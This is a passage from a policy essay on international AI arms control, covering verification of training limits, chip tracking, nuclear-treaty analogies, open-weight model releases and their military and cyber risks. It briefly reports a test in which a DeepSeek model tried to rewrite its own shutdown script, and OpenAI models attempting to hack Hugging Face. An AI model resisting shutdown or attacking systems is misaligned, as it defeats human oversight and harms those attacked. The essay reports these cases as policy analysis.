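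Now suppose both states agree to restrain themselves and let inspectors in. The inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a cheat, and if they do, both sides arm and get 1. A state that cheats can expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, while an honest one gets 3. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/3. Inspectors can miss up to two-thirds of violations and still remove the incentive to cheat, because a state loses 2 if it is caught and gains only 1 if it isn't.

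Inspection also exposes secrets. Suppose this lowers each side's payoff by *c*, whether or not it cheats. The loss does not affect the temptation to cheat, but it reduces the value of the deal to 3 − *c*. With no deal each side gets 1, so the deal is worth making only if *c* ≤ 2.

The difficulty comes when better detection means exposing more. At a commercial data centre, which holds few military secrets, the loss from exposure, *c*, might equal 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. With inspection that just reaches *p* = 1/3, each side then loses 1 and keeps 2, which is better than an arms race. At a military headquarters, *c* might equal 9*p*. For the same chance of detection, each side then loses 3 and keeps nothing, so both would rather arm.

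Higher stakes make a deal harder to sustain. If a state believed that superintelligence would give it permanent supremacy, it might value being the only one to arm at 10. Inspectors would then need a 7/9 chance (about 78%) of catching a cheat. At the commercial data centre, inspection this thorough would impose a loss of about 2.3, so the deal would fail even there.

Better instruments can save a deal by raising *p* without raising *c*. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty allowed only limited inspections, and the Americans devised a factory sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate can also help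 by reporting only whether a state has complied, if both sides trust it to keep everything else secret. Many governments would not trust one to do so after the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

### Why AI looks like a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies to find out which kinds states manage to limit. They rated each one on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector would see.

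Arms control has the worst prospects where a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. One analysis calls this combination the "dead zone" and places cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 in it. States have agreed almost no limits on these. The exception is the convention banning biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

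Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence agencies could tell what they were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States insisted was not a weapon but could not prove it. The Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that inspections might settle such questions but would reveal too much about American satellites.

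Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian AI look alike from outside, and an inspector who examined the code closely enough to tell them apart might learn about many other military systems and commercial products. They suggest that states would do better to limit how people use AI than which AI they possess, even though a violation would then be discovered only after it had done harm.

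Their prediction is convincing for any rule that forbids military AI and permits civilian AI. It is much weaker for a rule that applies to both, because inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to limit tanks. Spies could easily have checked compliance with such a ban, but it would have done enormous damage to the economy. A ban on training very large models for any purpose would also be easier to check, but would do some of the same economic damage.

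### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing anyone could put into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations, would be illegal.
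- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor it.
- Smaller training runs would need no permission.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times as much as the draft would allow. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

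The draft would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with less computing. If past trends continue, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability will fall by a factor of three each year. After four years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the bottom of the monitored range. Single inventions can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the draft argues may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

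They acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and create openings for authoritarian abuse, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. They accept these costs because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. A government that thinks this unlikely would gain much less from the deal, and might refuse it even if the inspections worked perfectly. The draft is still useful for judging what inspectors can do, because it sets limits they could measure.

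### Counting the chips

Inspectors have to find AI chips before they can monitor them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task of finding them into tracking new chips and searching for existing ones.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip's serial number and follow it to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

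Existing chips are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and another 1.12 million to China, but not to particular companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites and had no power to demand records.

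Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, mainly because of its cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from other buildings. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them could complete a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP training run in less than three days. The chips would cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices, which is too much for most criminals but easily affordable for a government.

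The limit of 16 chips makes more sense given that 16 H100s, at the same speed, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rule-breaker would have to gather many more. But an illegal group of 17 chips is about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably detect. Building permits, electricity bills, informers and surprise visits would help inspectors, though small sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models become cheaper to train, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of any agreement to fail.

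China's smugglers already have a lot of experience moving chips undetected. The inspectors' job would get slightly easier over time, since old chips wear out and new ones are much faster. But the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the world's total.

### Inspecting data centres and training records

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as possible now because they need no new technology. However, inspections need a lot of staff, and inspectors cannot tell what the chips did between visits. The draft agreement would therefore give inspectors permanent access at first. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which inspectors can easily confirm.

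A ban on large training runs needs more than a count of machines, since the same data centre may spend one week answering customers' questions and the next training a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how inspectors could check a developer's account of its work. In a simple version:

1. The developer declares every large job and keeps the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of training.
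2. Inspectors pick a short stretch of the training at random and repeat it on a small set of computers that both sides guard. If the declaration is true, they should get the same result.
3. They add up the computing in all the declared jobs and compare it with what the chips could have done, using measurements such as electricity consumption.

The last step has to be accurate because even a small gap in the records could hide a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ useful operations in a month, and 10% of that would be enough for such a run. A developer might blame the gap on broken chips or idle time, and inspectors would need measurements good enough to check this explanation. A developer could also design code and data to pass the random check, and researchers have not solved that problem.

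Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. An agreement could use the human sources almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and punished informers. The technical methods could be much more reliable, but a determined state could probably evade them until researchers have done much more work.

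*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, instead of attaching a device to every chip or server. This is meant to reduce the amount of equipment that rivals would have to trust. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how the computers were used, but would still need other methods to decide whether that use was legal.

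Limits on research are harder to check because ideas can be developed without a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants, reviews of training code and protection for whistleblowers, and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. The draft agreement relies partly on how few people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Its estimate is thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough to interview. Interviews would become less useful if AI systems did more of the research, because fewer people would know enough to report a violation.

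All these checks put trade secrets at risk, and a spy among the inspectors might try to steal a model's weights. Baker and colleagues propose that guarded computers analyse the evidence and reveal as little as possible, much as the missile sensor was meant to do. They also warn that verification can concentrate power. An inspectorate that could shut down any data centre in the world would itself be very powerful, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

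### Why military use is harder to check than training

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Sixteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, have 1,280 gigabytes in total. An army could therefore run such a model on 16 H100s without exceeding the number of chips the draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

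Finding the room would tell an inspector little about its use, since the same chips and model can serve both payroll and targeting. To learn what the army was doing, the inspector would have to read the officers' prompts, which would reveal the army's targets, its intelligence sources and perhaps its plans for the next day. In the worked example, this is the headquarters where the harm from inspection outweighs the benefit of the agreement. An army could also adapt an existing model to targeting by retraining it on a small set of its own data, which would take too little computing to need permission.

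Most peace campaigners want different limits from the ones inspectors could check best. A ceiling on training would be fairly easy to monitor, at least while leading models need huge data centres, but it would let armies keep every model they already have. A ban on AI in targeting would stop much of what campaigners object to, but a government could break it for years without outsiders knowing.

Compliance with rules about behaviour can be checked only in part. After the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, investigators found no antenna and recovered code from the onboard computer. Similar evidence could support a charge that a state had broken a ban on autonomous attack, though the state would deny it and the victims would already be dead. Software that only recommends targets leaves no such trace, because a bomb crater looks the same whether a person or software chose the target. Armies could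 keep sealed records of how they selected each target and let a neutral body open them only after a suspicious strike. That would expose far fewer secrets than constant inspection, but the army under suspicion would have kept the records itself.

Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz say the researchers' methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method would show only what a model could do, and checking compliance with a treaty on targeting would also require evidence of what officers had asked the model to do.

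### The Baruch Plan

States have twice tried to limit nuclear weapons while sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect other atomic activities and spread the peaceful benefits. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

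Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. It also refused to give up its veto and did not want foreigners inspecting its industry. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

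Each side had good reason to fear the other's plan. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs. In the worked example, this outcome is worth 0 to the Soviet Union and 4 to the United States. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin already had a bomb programme and may never have intended to stop it, so a better timetable might not have saved the talks.

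An AI agreement could fail in the same way if China had to admit inspectors while American companies went on training better models. The draft on superintelligence avoids most of this problem by applying the same limits to both countries. But it would leave existing models in use, so the country that was ahead when it took effect would keep some of its advantage. Chinese negotiators would probably notice that, and American negotiators would complain about giving up the chance to extend the advantage.

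### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful, partly because it required less of the states that already had the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined.

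States accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear technology is, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, hard to distinguish but not widely integrated. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to look inside to tell which. But reactors usually stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely by reassuring Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

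The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has serious gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq was a member when it hid a weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The nuclear powers have not disarmed, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

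An AI version of nuclear non-proliferation agreements would offer countries medical, scientific and educational AI if they gave up training the largest models and let inspectors into their data centres. Most would give up little, since they could not afford to train such models anyway. But an army could use the civilian AI without converting it first. Nuclear fuel is harder to divert to weapons. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs around 90%, and raising the concentration takes equipment that inspectors can look for.

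The exchange would also leave control of AI very unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest from having them, and many of the rest still resent it. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, the training limits would apply to everyone, but only the United States and China would initially sit on the council in charge. A country that gave up training large models might get useful AI in return, but unless the council expanded, it would have no vote on when the limits should end.

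## Publishing model weights for anyone to use

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives the model away without requiring inspections or promises in return, and it cannot take the files back. Publication is the simplest way to spread AI beyond a few companies, but it gives armies and criminals the same access as schools.

### What changes when the weights are public

A hospital that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, keep patients' records in the building, adapt the model to its work and use the same version for years. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists such benefits and adds that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori,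 a language with no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

Release therefore democratises use and development, but most people cannot run the largest models themselves. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A student would have to rent access from a company that has the chips, but several companies can offer the same model, so no single company decides who may use it.

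The public also learns less about these models than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

The developer also loses the controls it has over a hosted service. The model keeps any refusals it was trained to give, but AISI warns that users who have the weights can often undo that training easily. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A downloaded copy runs without such guardrails unless the person running it adds them.

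Publishing a model's weights also defeats any ban on military use that relies on the supplier to enforce it. Anthropic could refuse a contract clause the Pentagon asked for because the Pentagon wanted its models. A company that has published its best model can withhold only its next one. A treaty that bound armies would still apply, but investigators would have no provider's records to consult.

### The Llama licence and the Chinese army

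A developer can attach a licence to its weights. Meta's terms for its early Llama models required any service with more than 700 million users to ask for permission, and they prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military assistant they had built from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that two of the researchers' institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers trained the model further on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. They wrote that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they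 measured this.

The paper proves that researchers inside the Chinese army adapted Llama and hoped to use the result, ChatBIT, in planning and command, but not that any unit has used it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments that most models learn from. That comparison is a little misleading, because Meta had already done the expensive pre-training, and adapting a finished model takes far less data. But she was right to doubt the results, since the researchers revealed so little about them.

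Meta called the use unauthorised and could do little else. A licence can be enforced against a company with offices and customers in a country whose courts will hear the case. Meta can enforce the 700-million-user clause because the few companies that large are easy to identify. It cannot enforce its terms in this way against a Chinese military laboratory. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft manufacturer, on using Llama to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Other developers do not try to exclude armies. DeepSeek, for example, publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

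### Llama and DeepSeek in military hands

Within days of the ChatBIT story, Meta opened Llama to US agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta's president of global affairs announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the contractor Scale AI was already tuning Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Oracle used Llama to combine maintenance documents so that technicians could repair aircraft faster. Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and extended the offer to more countries in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

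A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Meta's change of terms as an example of a company apparently ignoring its ethical principles. However, Meta had a practical reason for the change, because its old terms restrained only the armies that respected licences, and one army had ignored them.

The evidence that armies use these models in operations is weaker than the evidence that they want to. In a table based on public data up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT and Scale AI's Defense Llama as demonstrated and Israel's Lavender as deployed. The later DeepSeek simulations at Xi'an Technological University are also research. The Belfer Center study group presents them as a digital testing ground for future conflicts, not as a tool that commanders rely on.

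The lack of public proof that armies use published models is weak evidence that they don't, because a copy running on a classified network sends no data to its developer. Armies have adopted other civilian products against their makers' wishes. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) cites DJI, a Chinese company that publicly opposes any weaponisation of its drones. Both armies in Ukraine have used commercial drones anyway, and DJI's have appeared there on a massive scale.

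### A biology trial with 153 novices

Many fears about misuse concern biological weapons. Judging these fears requires knowing how much a model helps someone who already has internet access. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience.

The participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced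 them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

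The models of mid-2025 therefore probably added a little to what the internet already offered. A very large effect is unlikely, but a moderate one is plausible. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The setting was also easier than real life in some ways, since the researchers provided the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks.

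All the models in the trial were closed, but their safety classifiers were off, so participants were in roughly the same position as someone with a downloaded model. The models' age is a bigger obstacle to applying the result today, because open-weight models now match closed ones from around the middle of 2026, which are about a year newer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and it cannot show that publishing a current model is safe.

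### Hacking tests of newer open-weight models

More recently, AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks to attack. The better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers.

In July the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated network of about 20 company machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American closed models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten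 attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven.

In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence.

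A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can be run repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, early failures might alert someone, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also designed to have a way through, and the model started with a foothold in the network.

Unlike the biology trial, these tests had no comparison group of people working without AI. They measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps an attacker. A skilled gang already has its own tools, so it would mainly gain cheap labour. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the older closed models it resembles. A beginner might become able to do things they couldn't do before, but these results don't show how many beginners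 would succeed.

Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so the release of Kimi K3 raised how far the public could get with a downloadable model from step 11 to step 17. Stronger closed models were also on sale, but customers got them with safeguards that the testers had switched off for their tests.

### How far open models trail, and why China leads

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind closed ones throughout 2026. Epoch AI measures the delay on its general capability index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures it for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it.

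| Source | What it measures | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Benchmark scores | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models. Amazon (2026) published a comparison with its new model, Ergo. On a public programming test called DeepSWE, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of the 75.2 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On software tasks that Amazon had kept private, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable 78.7. The gap was widest on Amazon's longest tasks, where Fable scored 72.6 and the best open-weight model only 20.5. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to. Amazon's private tasks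 may have favoured its own model, but that would not explain why closed rivals did so much better than open models. On long, difficult work, open models are probably more than three months behind closed ones.

Chinese companies lead among open models. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks. Chinese developers may publish their weights partly because they are short of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could. If the chip shortage is part of the reason, American chip controls may have encouraged the releases that now compete with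 American companies.

Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. According to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), customers had told the company they wanted one from a US provider. Ergo came first among open models on all three of Amazon's private tests, and on the software tasks it was faster than Kimi and about 10% cheaper. It also led the American open models on every coding benchmark Amazon reported.

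### Security arguments for and against release

Governments can have good security reasons to want open models. A defence ministry with its own copy of a model can use it without a supplier's permission, and no foreign government can switch that copy off. The US armed forces already depend on open software. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux. The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might disable or restrict Claude would hardly arise with a model that Pentagon staff could retrain themselves.

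That independence has limits. If Beijing ends the releases, a country that builds its services on Chinese models keeps the copies it has but won't receive better ones. It also still needs chips to run the models. And it may inherit the developer's politics because, as Webster notes, Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights.

Public weights allow more scrutiny than a closed service does, because researchers anywhere can test the model for faults and publish what they find. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, and researchers usually do not know what data the model learned from, so they could miss a hidden weakness for years.

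Publication also prevents any one company or government from controlling everyone's access. When models from OpenAI tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder. A defender that had only hosted models might have needed help from the company whose models were attacking it. But as Dickens warns, spreading power makes everyone safer only if attack does not become much easier than defence.

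The argument both superpowers make most openly for publishing model weights is that it increases their influence abroad. Webster observes that Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Clegg argued in 2024 that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than China's.

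A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot restrict them to allies. Boulanin and colleagues warn that open release of highly capable models could affect how countries compete in military AI. A weaker army can catch up by downloading a model that a richer one paid to develop. AISI adds that the delay between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If companies published their best models immediately, hospitals and power companies would face new methods of attack without that time.

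How much a country gains by withholding a model depends on what its rivals can already download. The Chinese army gains little from Ergo that it could not get from Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would gain much more if Fable 5.2 were published, since no open-weight model comes near Fable 5.2 on Amazon's longest tasks. A blanket rule for or against release would treat these two cases alike.

### American and Chinese policy

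The United States does not prohibit companies from publishing model weights. According to CSIS, the Biden administration's main report on the subject advised against restricting them, but acknowledged that it could not determine whether the additional risks of open models outweighed their benefits. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recognised the value of open models for American leadership. By September 2026 the government had "debated a ban and declined it", in Mozilla's words, and in November it abolished its unused export category for model weights.

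It is a little odd that an American company may need a licence to send chips to a data centre that serves Chinese customers, yet can publish a model that took thousands of such chips to train. Allowing publication makes more sense while China's own open models are as good as America's, because America then gives up little by releasing a model and may win customers.

China has encouraged open models while keeping the power to stop them. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 17 July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness" and also called for "security and controllability". Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two.

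On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind AI agents that serve national defence, and behind large models trained on key sensitive national data. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would also cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access from abroad to hosted models. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open source or academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

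That exemption protects the models people have already downloaded. It is less clear whether a company could publish a new model containing restricted technology and then claim the exemption. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can end the releases, but not that it is about to do so.

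In a policy of 3 December, DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, but it now approves hosted services and weight downloads separately, so it may approve a model for hosting without approving its weights for download.

### When a model becomes too dangerous to publish

DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models available online. This is a sensible way to find out what a release adds, but it has two weaknesses. First, closed models come with safeguards that downloaded ones lack, so a downloaded model of equal ability can be more dangerous. Second, seven releases that each improve a dangerous ability by 10% would almost double it, although none would look alarming compared with the one before. The test also relies on DeepSeek to assess its own models.

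AISI is more concerned with absolute ability. It warns that publishing a highly capable hacking model creates a permanent risk. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether this would happen, and Kimi K3 was still well short of that level in July.

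Webster thinks Beijing could also change its mind if hacking with open models began to threaten Chinese interests. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change it, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise in secret. Analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) also expect that policy may shift as open models approach the frontier.

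A better threshold would combine both tests. A developer should withhold the weights if the model lets people without expertise do serious damage that they could not do with the internet and the models already public. Testing for this in biology means repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. In hacking, it means using simulated networks with active defenders, and including a comparison group without the new model.

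By that standard, the published evidence justifies neither withdrawing support from open models as a whole nor publishing the strongest closed models. The two dangers also call for different remedies. Software companies can repair many flaws if they have a few months' warning, so a developer could give vetted defenders hosted access to a model first and publish its weights later. No comparable repair exists for a dangerous virus, so waiting six months would not reduce the danger of publishing a model that made one much easier to produce.

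## Controlled access and shared computing power

Giving vetted defenders a model before anyone else is one of several ways to widen access while keeping the weights private. A company can also sell the public hosted access, with safeguards. Governments can build their own models, fund computing centres for universities and small firms to share, or supply chips and models to other states. Providers can usually refuse or withdraw these things, which reassures security agencies but worries those who depend on them.

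| Form of access | Who decides | Who can lose access | What a security agency gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hosted access | The company, within export rules | Any customer, or a whole country | Records of misuse and a way to stop it | Rivals can use the model and try to copy its abilities |
| Vetted access | The company, sometimes with its government | Anyone who fails the checks or breaks the rules | Strong tools for defence | An approved user may misuse them |
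| Public computing centre | A public body that allots time | Applicants it turns down | Skilled people and machines at home | More projects to watch and more machines to guard |
| Publicly built model | The state or university that trains it | Users of a hosted model, but nobody who has downloaded the weights | A model that no foreign government can withdraw | Reliance on a weaker model |
| Supply to another state | Both governments and the suppliers | The whole receiving country | Influence for the supplier, capacity for the recipient | Leaks for the supplier, dependence for the recipient |

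### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all users because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is less restricted. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, so access to Mythos depends on a customer's credentials rather than on paying more.

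Much of the difference comes from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous work. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. When they blocked a request to the June version of Fable 5, an older, weaker model answered instead.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. Vetting lets the company keep the filter strict for unvetted users and relax it for people whose ordinary work would repeatedly trigger it.

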